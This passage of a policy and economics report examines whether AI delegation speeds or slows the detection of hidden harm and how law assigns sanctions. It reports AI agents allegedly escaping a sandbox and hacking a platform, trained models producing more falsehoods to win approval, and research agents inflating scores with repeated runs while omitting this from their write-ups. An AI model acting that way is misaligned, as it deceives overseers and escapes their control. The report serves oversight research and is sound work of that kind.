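These six cases don't show which of these factors matters most, because the factors occur together. For example, Cruise is the only case with an injury on a public street and also the only one with an outside regulator that could withdraw a permit immediately. The cases also don't show how long such systems usually run, because they include only systems that were exposed.

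### From fixed rules to agents

The oldest of these systems were also the simplest to check. Robodebt's error can be stated in one sentence, and a lawyer could see the problem before the scheme began. MiDAS applied the same rules to every worker, so a reviewer could count its mistakes years later. A model like GPT-4o is harder to check because it can answer the same question differently on different days. One update can also reach hundreds of millions of people over a weekend, while Robodebt took years to reach fewer than half a million.

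Today's AI agents can also affect people who never chose to use them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Four nonprofit groups filed the complaint against five AI companies in November, and no court has ruled on it. The groups say OpenAI discovered the escape only days later, and that AI companies then began investigating dozens, and eventually thousands, of other incidents. Their examples include unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

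A lag of days is much shorter than Horizon's ten years. But the platform, the health agency and the police keep their own records and can recognize an intrusion or a false report, while a patient whose coverage ends three weeks after a fall has only a letter to go on.

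## Does AI delegation make concealed harm harder or easier to detect?

Much of the saving from AI delegation comes from skipping human review, which leaves more room for concealed harm. A doctor may need half an hour with a patient's file to decide whether the patient should have another week of rehabilitation, while software can decide in a second. If the doctor still has to read the file to check the software, the insurer saves almost nothing. But delegation can also make harm easier to detect, because an outsider can question a chatbot thousands of times and count the wrong answers, a test that would be impractical with a doctor.

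### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. The cost of having an AI system do the task is

H / (K(A + P))

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private data. The cost of having a person verify the result is

wt / S

where w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience and t is the feedback time, meaning how long it takes for the true outcome to become known.

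Doubling computing power halves the cost of having an AI do a task but leaves the cost of having a person verify it unchanged. Suppose an AI system reviews an insurance claim for $8 and a person checks the result for $20. An insurer that checks every result spends $28 per claim, 3.5 times as much as a rival that skips the check. If the AI's cost falls to $1, the first insurer spends $21 per claim, 21 times as much as its rival.

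Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI systems can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably verify. This difference can understate the danger because the two shares may cover different tasks. Suppose AI systems can affordably do 60 of 100 tasks and people can affordably verify 50, so the gap is 10 percentage points. If only 35 tasks are in both groups, AI systems can do 25 tasks that nobody can afford to check. The gap could even be zero while many such tasks remain.

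Slow feedback makes verification expensive. A programmer learns within milliseconds that a program won't run, but an investor in a new company may wait years to learn whether the investment was good. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, a result that takes five years to appear costs 1,825 times as much to verify as one that takes a day. That ratio seems too steep, since nobody pays an expert to sit and wait. They reply that the expert is responsible for the outcome throughout, and that experience helps experts predict it sooner. Whatever the exact ratio, the tasks that are expensive to verify tend to be those where harm would take a long time to surface anyway.

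A firm in this model spends on verification only as much as it expects to save in liability. If it expects to pay for none of the harm, it checks almost nothing, and deploying unverified systems becomes the profitable choice. The careless insurer had a one-third chance of paying after eight years and discounted at 10 percent, so even if the penalty equaled the harm, each dollar of harm would count as only about 16 cents in its decision. A late and uncertain penalty discourages the checks that might have revealed the harm sooner.

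Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, because people learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work, and firms are handing that work to AI. They cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If this continues, the shortage of experts will become serious only when today's experts retire.

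### Does checking have to take human time?

The argument depends on the assumption that people do the verification, which is false for some kinds of work. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, however long it took to find. Catalini and colleagues accept this and call such cases "easy verification". Their model is also theoretical and includes no measurements of the two costs.

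AI systems also increasingly check other AI systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI (2026) that AI developers now use AI to write tests and check code as well as to write the code. If a machine can do the checking, more computing power makes verification cheaper too.

Catalini and colleagues warn that adding a second AI checker can create false confidence. Suppose one checker misses 10 percent of errors. A second with the same miss rate would reduce the total missed to 1 percent if the two made mistakes independently. But if both learned from similar data and share the same blind spots, the second may catch nothing new, leaving the total at 10 percent. The firm's records would show two approvals in either case.

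*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives a reason to take the warning seriously. It uses an AI reviewer to grade research papers that AI agents wrote, and lists among its limitations that the reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Human experts are having trouble too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the AI abilities that matter for AI research "are getting harder to measure".

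A stronger objection to the model is that checkers don't have to look at everything. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to check samples, and they point out that the verified share of the work shrinks as AI systems do more. But that share hardly matters for finding a common error. If 5 percent of an insurer's refusals are wrong, a random sample of 100 refusals has a 99 percent chance of including at least one wrong one, and will include about five on average. At half an hour per file, checking the sample takes 50 hours, whether the insurer refused ten thousand claims or ten million.

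Sampling is a poor way to find rare harms. To have a 95 percent chance of finding an error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, a reviewer would need to check about 300,000 files. Sampling also helps less when an AI agent does a different job each time, because one job reveals little about the next. Reviewers' time is therefore a real limit on detecting rare disasters and harm in unusual projects, but it is a weak excuse for an insurer that makes the same kind of decision every day. Such an insurer usually lacks a person who has access to the files and wants to know whether the decisions cause harm.

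### Systems that learn to please the measure

Errors are harder to find when they improve the figures people look at. An AI system that learns from sales or clicks may make more of these errors over time, even if nobody wants it to.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou trained the two small models on the winning versions. A second method, called text feedback, also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each message. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for falsehoods and other problems.

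The abstract reports 6.3 percent more sales alongside 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, 4.9 percent more votes alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation, and 7.5 percent more engagement alongside 188.6 percent more disinformation. The first two pairs are misleading because the sales gain and the rise in deception come from different training methods, and the gain in votes and the rise in disinformation come from different models. Each row of the table compares one model before and after training with the text feedback method.

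| Task | Model | How often the trained model beat the untrained one | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

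Falsehoods increased in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another, a trained model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But Llama's social media posts became more truthful while winning more often, so competition for attention doesn't always reward lying.

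Some of the increases could easily be chance. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, and Llama's false sales pitches rose only from about 23 to 27. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance.

The audience was also artificial. El and Zou partly addressed this by asking real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but not that the falsehoods were the reason.

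The changes would be hard for an outsider to notice. A tester would need about 500 posts from each version to reliably detect Qwen's change on social media, and about 36,000 pitches from each to detect Llama's change in sales, if it is real. The tester would also need the old version for comparison, and companies often withdraw old models.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) found a related problem in much more capable models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had published in a recent paper the models had never seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement.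 Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method is useless. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average.

The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model it was training. In its final write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. Both write-ups also described methods that did little as if they were important and new. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior.

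The researchers had to check every result, which supports Catalini and colleagues' claim that verification is a bottleneck. But the transcripts made checking easier because the models wrote down what they were doing and why, whereas DuPont's executives had their staff learn to avoid leaving a paper trail. A customer who received only the final write-up would not have had the transcripts.

The case covers one research task and a few models, so it can't show how often AI agents overstate their work. But newer models did not clearly solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with a method derived from the human researchers' work, which it probably learned in training, but it did not mention that work.

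### Fewer witnesses, more evidence

In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed about one in six of the frauds that outsiders or staff brought to light. If software replaces most of the people who see a firm's decisions, fewer people will be able to report a harmful practice.

Suppose 200 reviewers handle an insurer's claims, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting a harmful practice to someone outside the company. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87 percent. If software replaces all but five of them, the chance falls to 5 percent.

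The real difference is probably smaller. Reviewers don't act independently, because they talk to each other and fear the same managers. A reviewer may also see only a few odd refusals, while an engineer who maintains the software can see the refusal rate for the whole country. Five engineers who understand the pattern could therefore be a greater threat to a dishonest insurer than 200 reviewers who have each seen only a few cases.

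Faulty software can also make the same error in every city, whereas two hundred careless reviewers make many different ones. Outsiders can find such an error by submitting many similar cases, if the system accepts cases from the public.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded, commissioned the consulting firm Dewey Digital to run the test. The testers took common questions from Google's search suggestions, asked them about every candidate in 63 close races, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

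In an October sample of chatbot answers about how to vote, 13.9 percent were inaccurate or outdated. Gardner reports that 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example by causing someone to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated facts, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Spanish, 32 percent of the voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

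Other outsiders found similar problems at about the same time. On September 10, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. For a Washington Post investigation, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots with addresses in every American county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. None of these testers needed a whistleblower, a court order or the companies' internal records.

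McQue (2026) reported Gardner's results to a national audience on the public radio network NPR on November 2, a week after they were published, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, and four listed candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

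Detection was fast in this case, but not fast enough to help everyone. Many states had closed voter registration before Gardner published the October results, so anyone who had missed the deadline because of a chatbot could no longer fix it.

It was also an easy case to check, because anyone can ask a chatbot when registration closes and election offices publish the correct answer. But nobody outside UnitedHealth can send an invented patient to nH Predict, and there is no official list of how many days of rehabilitation each patient needs. Comparing insurers' refusal rates might not reveal a problem either, because Humana used the same tool and could make similar mistakes.

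The voter guides had a related weakness. Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots often repeated errors from websites that also seemed to be AI-generated. A voter who checked one chatbot's answer against another's might therefore miss an error that both had repeated.

### Investigators with AI

Regulators and auditors can demand records that outsiders never see, and AI can help them read those records faster. Their main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 entries in a company's books is fraudulent, and a program flags every fraudulent entry but also 1 percent of the honest ones. In a million entries, it will flag 100 frauds and about 10,000 honest entries, so an auditor would have to examine about a hundred flagged entries to find each fraud.

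*AuditCopilot* (2025) tests whether language models can reduce this burden. On artificial bookkeeping data, the rule-based tests that auditors traditionally use found 90 percent of the suspicious entries and raised 942 false alarms. A small language model, Mistral-8B, found 98 percent and raised 12 false alarms. GPT-5-mini found all of them but raised 466.

The results are partly due to Isolation Forest, an older statistical method for finding unusual entries, which the researchers combined with the language models. Without it, false alarms from another model, Gemma-7B, rose from 32 to 1,973. The results are promising, but the books were artificial, so no manager was trying to fool the auditor.

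Two later tests come closer to an auditor's work, with worse results:

- *FinVerBench* (2026) asks models to tell correct financial statements from ones with planted errors. Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged 95 to 100 percent of the correct statements as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes on the same set of statements.
- *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real company reports and SEC enforcement documents. Strong models showed only a limited ability to connect the figures, the managers' explanations and known methods of fraud.

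The nine runs used models from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and they all erred by objecting too much. An auditor who bought a second opinion from a different company might therefore have got the same wrong answer. Anyone would soon notice a tool that objects to everything, but a shared tendency to overlook fraud would be much harder to notice. The excessive objections may also be easy to fix, because the models were told to look for errors and a different prompt could make them less suspicious. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the test.

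PYMNTS's *CFOs' Old Controls Face an SEC Armed With AI* (2026) describes how the SEC is trying to modernize its search for financial misconduct with analytics and AI. In August 2026, the agency also set up a special unit for accounting fraud (Cohn, *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement*, 2026).

So far these efforts have not produced more cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion. The agency's leaders say they don't judge success by these numbers and regard the year as a starting point. The decline may reflect their priorities more than the quality of the tools, and the accounting unit was less than two months old when the year ended. But better detection won't necessarily deter more fraud if the regulator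 brings fewer cases.

Companies also change their behavior when they know machines are reading. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Many investors use software that counts positive and negative words in these reports.

In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that count as negative in financial reports. Investors could build the list into their software, and companies could see which words to avoid. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* that companies whose reports had many machine readers then cut back on those words more than other companies did. The companies with many machine readers did not cut back as much on words that only dictionaries for human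 readers class as negative, so they were probably responding to the software and not simply becoming more cheerful.

Executives at companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited to software that analyzes speech. Cao and colleagues warn that adapting to machines in this way could lead to manipulation and collusion.

Choosing a milder word is a minor form of metric gaming because the company improves its score without improving its business, though it is not fraud and may not hide any harm. Cao's *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* summarizes the published version of the study, which found that the effect was stronger at companies that needed outside money and at those with a lower risk of lawsuits. The second finding suggests that the threat of being sued restrains even this mild gaming.

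A company could respond to a fraud detector in the same way. If it can get a copy of the software, it can test its draft report and rewrite it until no warning appears. Keeping the software secret would make this harder, but an honest company that triggers a false alarm would then struggle to defend itself. Even a perfect detector of false accounts would miss wrongly refused insurance claims, which a regulator can find only by examining the claims.

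### What shortens or lengthens the lag

Suppose that before an insurer adopts AI, there is a 20 percent chance each year that an employee exposes a harmful practice and a 5 percent chance that an outsider does. If these chances are independent, the harm stays hidden for about four years on average. After the insurer replaces most of its reviewers with software, the chance that an employee exposes the harm falls to 5 percent. If the chance that an outsider does stays the same, the average time to exposure grows to about ten years. But if outsiders can now test the software and their chance of exposing the harm rises to 30 percent, the average falls to about three years.

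The numbers are invented, but they show why the same technology can have opposite effects. It depends mainly on whether outsiders can test the system and whether they can recognize a wrong answer:

| What the AI system does | Can outsiders test it? | When can they tell that it was wrong? | Likely effect on the detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about voting | Yes, anyone can ask | At once, from official sources | Shorter |
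| Screens job applicants | Partly, with invented applications | Often never, since nobody sees how rejected applicants would have worked | Could go either way |
| Decides insurance claims | Not without the insurer's files | Months later, if the patient appeals or gets worse | Longer |
| Carries out a research project | Only by checking or repeating the work | Days to years later | Longer, unless the transcripts are available |
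| Prepares a company's accounts | Auditors and regulators can check the records | When the figures don't match the cash | Shorter, if investigators use AI well |

A company's choices can move a system from one group to another. If an insurer let independent doctors examine a random sample of its refusals each month, they could find a common error in a few weeks of work. An insurer with something to hide has little reason to allow this, and one that doesn't know about the harm may see no need for it.

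Outside tests can also lose their value once companies know what is in them. A developer could correct a chatbot's answers to the questions that testers usually ask and leave similar errors elsewhere. Voters who ask the same questions would still benefit, but testers would need new questions to find out whether the chatbot had become more accurate in general.

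## Once harm from an AI system is known, does the sanction come sooner?

Testers can publish a chatbot's wrong answers within days of finding them, but years may pass before anyone pays for the damage. The lawsuits over Cigna's and UnitedHealth's algorithms both began in 2023, and neither had led to a judgment by August 2026. No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for the deaths its users' families blame on ChatGPT. This pace isn't unusually slow, since the process took more than four years on average when American authorities pursued companies for false financial accounts.

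The AI cases are too recent to show whether AI shortens the time between exposure and sanction. The best available evidence is how AI and the new laws change each step between exposure and payment. In those steps, victims or regulators have to get the records, prove what caused the harm, establish who is liable and collect the money.

### Getting the records

An AI system can automatically log the input, output and software version for every decision, leaving the kind of paper trail that DuPont taught its staff to avoid. The EU's AI Act will make such logs compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, requires these systems to be able to log events throughout their lifetime.

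The company that uses the system (the deployer) must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for developers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so a victim may first have to find out which company holds them.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with most detection lags. If a faulty system runs for two years before exposure and its operator keeps logs only for the minimum period, three quarters of the system's decisions have no log. After eight years, 94 percent have none. The remaining logs could still reveal a recurring error, but someone whose claim the system refused in the first year may be unable to show that the error affected them.

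Other laws can require longer storage, and an American company must preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Until then, it can routinely delete old logs. Shapira and Zingales recommend penalties for destroying evidence, but those penalties would be hard to apply to a company that deleted its logs before anyone complained.

The EU has also postponed the duty to keep logs, which was due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved it to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and companies can keep selling new copies of them. Systems meant for public authorities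 must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The exemption gives a company a reason to leave a flaw alone if fixing it would count as a significant change. This will probably matter less for chatbots, which developers replace every year or two, than for software like Horizon, which has run for more than 25 years. The act also has a gap for insurers, because its list of high-risk uses includes setting health insurance prices but not deciding private claims. A tool like PxDx might therefore never have to keep logs.

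Once investigators have the records, AI can help them read faster. At a minute per page, one lawyer would need about 17 years to read the nearly 2.1 million pages from Cigna, while software could sort them in days. Both sides can use it, but it should help plaintiffs more, because a large company could always afford many lawyers.

Disputes over what a company must disclose also cause delay. In the UnitedHealth case, 28 months passed between the lawsuit and the judge's order to hand over documents about the algorithm. Faster reading doesn't shorten these disputes, and cheaper drafting lets the company's lawyers file more objections.

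European regulators have stronger tools against stalling. The European Commission's AI Office can order a company to preserve documents and explain its system, and can inspect its premises. If the company refuses, the office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay. For a company with €10 billion in annual revenue, that is about €1.4 million a day, or €500 million for a year. The office has these powers mainly over systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems.

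### Proving what caused the harm

An AI system can be easier to examine than a human reviewer, who can't repeat a decision from three years ago exactly as they made it. An expert can give the system the same patient file with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes. This requires the original version, with its settings and data. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT while lawsuits over it were pending, so families who want to test it now depend on the company's copy.

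The AI Act only partly deals with this problem. After a serious incident, a developer must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the search for causes, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. It may then change the system. Developers often have a good reason to replace a dangerous version quickly, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. Requiring them to store a copy would preserve the evidence without keeping that version in use.

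The hard question in the chatbot cases is what would have happened to a distressed teenager if they had never used the chatbot. Testing even a perfect copy of the system can't settle this, because it shows only how the system behaves.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes some of this easier to prove. It treats software as a product, and an injured person does not have to show that the developer was careless. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

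- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

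These rules should shorten cases where a company would otherwise gain by withholding records. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the company still has, so a company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months may escape the presumption. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) also points out that liability still requires defect, damage and causation.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a patient left with a $198 bill or an applicant wrongly rejected for a job. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt it, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to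 appear, so a harm hidden as long as DuPont's could come to light after both limits had passed.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, as Burnat and Davidson report.

### Deciding who is liable

Delegating a decision to AI can add defendants. A rejected job applicant might blame the developer of a language model, the company that built screening software on it, or the employer that used the software. Each of them can blame the others. In cases involving chatbots, the developer can also blame the user.

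The Product Liability Directive avoids part of this dispute. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can argue about their shares later. A business that only uses the product is generally not liable under the directive, though it may be under other laws. An insurer, for example, owes its customers what their policies promise, no matter who wrote the software it used to deny a claim.

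Dividing responsibility among regulators can also delay a sanction. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under the office's control, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will.

### Collecting the money

AI probably changes this step the least. The largest developers can pay almost any likely damages award. But a small company can sell screening software to hundreds of employers while owning little that a court could seize. Joint liability helps only if another company is also liable and can pay.

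European consumer organizations have been able to sue collectively under the AI Act since July 27, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Collective suits matter most when each victim has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Until the act's postponed duties take effect, though, these suits can rely only on the parts that already apply.

The AI Office can also settle a case by accepting a company's binding promise to change, and may then impose no fine. This can stop harm quickly, but the company keeps what it earned. If the office does fine the company, the EU's Court of Justice can raise the fine as well as reduce it, so it is riskier to appeal only to delay payment. Apart from EU fines, interest on damages could also make delay less profitable, but courts rarely award enough interest to do so.

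The office can't impose a fine more than five years after a violation ends, subject to rules on interrupting that period. The period runs even if nobody has discovered the violation. A company that withdraws a harmful system in 2028 would normally be safe from a fine if nobody discovered the harm until 2034.

### Reporting incidents to the authorities

Regulators could start all four steps earlier if companies had to report harm themselves. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. With the longest reporting deadline, the total is 22 days, as long as California took to suspend Cruise's permits.

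But the reporting period starts only when the developer or deployer learns of the incident. A company that never examines its refusals may never learn that one of them injured a patient. The reporting duty formally started in August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems start, in December 2027 at the earliest.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the EU did not postpone the obligations for general-purpose models. To encourage reporting, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

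California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover large developers of the most advanced models. New York's final amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

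| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reports | Maximum penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, if the AI Office supervises | Older systems exempt until redesigned |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | Only a few developers |
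| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Only catastrophic risks and a few other severe incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Victims can't sue under it |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* is the source for the New York penalties and the lack of a right to sue. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A wrongly refused insurance claim would not count, and a single suicide after conversations with a chatbot probably wouldn't either.

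The American penalties are also small. Suppose a developer that reports an incident will pay $20 million in damages. If it hides the incident and gets caught, it pays the $20 million plus a fine. With a fine of $1 million, hiding is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 95 percent (20/21). With a fine of 3 percent of $10 billion in revenue, or $300 million, that threshold would be about 6 percent. The calculation leaves out reputational loss, which could be larger than the fine.

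The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't by itself repeal any state law, but a legal challenge could delay enforcement.

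### Why a vendor stops at the visible standard

Even a company that obeys all these rules may do little to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson explain why with a model of a vendor that sells an AI system to a business customer. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to inspect and how much effort to put into preventing harm (mitigation). The customer buys the system only if it meets a visible minimum standard, such as having certain documents and test results, and then decides how closely to monitor it. Regulators can punish the vendor only if there is evidence of harm, and the vendor controls part of that evidence.

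The vendor meets the minimum standard and stops. More openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely, and the customer is already willing to buy. After the purchase, the customer builds its work around the system and finds it expensive to switch. Discovering a fault is then less useful, because the customer can't credibly threaten to leave, so it monitors less. The vendor has less to fear and puts less effort into mitigation:

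e = min{θ, (λF / k)(H + Δ)}

Here e is mitigation, θ is the chance of harm without mitigation, λF is the size of the penalty and k is the cost of mitigation. H measures the pressure from evidence produced by the vendor's disclosures and the customer's monitoring, and Δ measures the pressure from independent audits. The vendor does more to prevent harm when penalties are larger, mitigation is cheaper or evidence is more likely to emerge, until no harm remains to prevent. Expected harm is θ − e.

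Burnat and Davidson's example sets θ at 0.6 and both the penalty and the cost of mitigation at 1. If t is the required level of openness, here 0.2, and m is the customer's monitoring, then

H = 1 − exp(−t − m) / (1 + m)

They compare three settings:

| Setting | Switching cost | Audit pressure (Δ) | Monitoring (m) | Mitigation (e) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer locked in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
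| Easier to switch, no audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, with audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last setting, audits alone would have eliminated the harm. Burnat and Davidson calculate that audit pressure of about 0.42 is enough in this example, however locked in the customer is. But their audit setting of 1 is extremely strong, because audits alone then make the vendor expect the full penalty whenever harm occurs. With audits a tenth as strong and a locked-in customer, the same equations give expected harm of 0.28, about the same as when switching is made easier. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real market.

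The model also assumes that the customer suffers from the harm. But an insurer may profit when software wrongly refuses a claim, and an employer may never notice the good applicants it loses. A customer that loses nothing has no reason to monitor, so expected harm is 0.42 whether or not the customer can switch vendors easily. Making it easier for insurers to change vendors would therefore do little about metric gaming.

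The model addresses the chance of punishment but not its speed, because the vendor chooses only once and the model contains no dates. Discounting the penalty can account for a delay. If the penalty arrives eight years late and the vendor discounts at 10 percent a year, it counts for 47 percent of its full value, and expected harm in the locked-in setting rises from 0.37 to 0.49. The model also has only one vendor, so it can't show whether a more careful rival would stay in business until the penalty arrived.

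### Audits, rewards and liability for outcomes

Independent audits look like the best remedy for harm that neither the customer nor the public can see. They can also bring sanctions sooner, because the evidence already exists when a case begins. Cost is a weak objection for routine decisions. If independent doctors charge $200 an hour and spend half an hour on each refusal, checking 100 refusals a month would cost $120,000 a year, a small sum for an insurer that gains $10 million a year from wrong refusals. Auditing an AI agent that does a different job each time would cost far more.

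The stronger objection is that audits can become another standard for companies to game. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the companies they examine can share an interest in looking rigorous. Enron committed fraud despite having an independent auditor, Arthur Andersen. An audit right is therefore most useful if the company can't choose the auditor, limit the data or block publication. Lawmakers have been reluctant to go that far. New York dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

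Whistleblower rewards can bring out evidence that auditors never see. Shapira and Zingales propose letting people with inside knowledge of pollution sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, as they already can for fraud against the government. The idea could suit AI systems because a few engineers may be able to see their errors.

But the size of the penalty limits the reward. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year and has 25 years left to work could risk $7.5 million by speaking up. Even if success is certain, a 15 percent share covers that only if the penalty is at least $50 million. The same share of California's $1 million maximum would be half a year's salary. SB 53 protects some employees against retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks, but it doesn't pay them.

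Rewards also attract false claims. If nine tips in ten are wrong and investigating each tip costs $500,000, finding one real case costs $5 million. That is worthwhile for a harm of $80 million but not for one of $2 million. Paying rewards only after a court imposes a penalty, and letting officials dismiss weak cases early, would avoid some of that cost.

Liability tied to outcomes would make a vendor pay whenever its system causes harm, even if nobody can show a defect or a broken rule. In the model, this works as well as an audit, because withholding documents no longer protects the vendor. In practice, somebody still has to notice the harm and trace it to the system, so this liability would work well for car crashes but badly for refused claims. Burnat and Davidson describe their version as a benchmark, not existing law.

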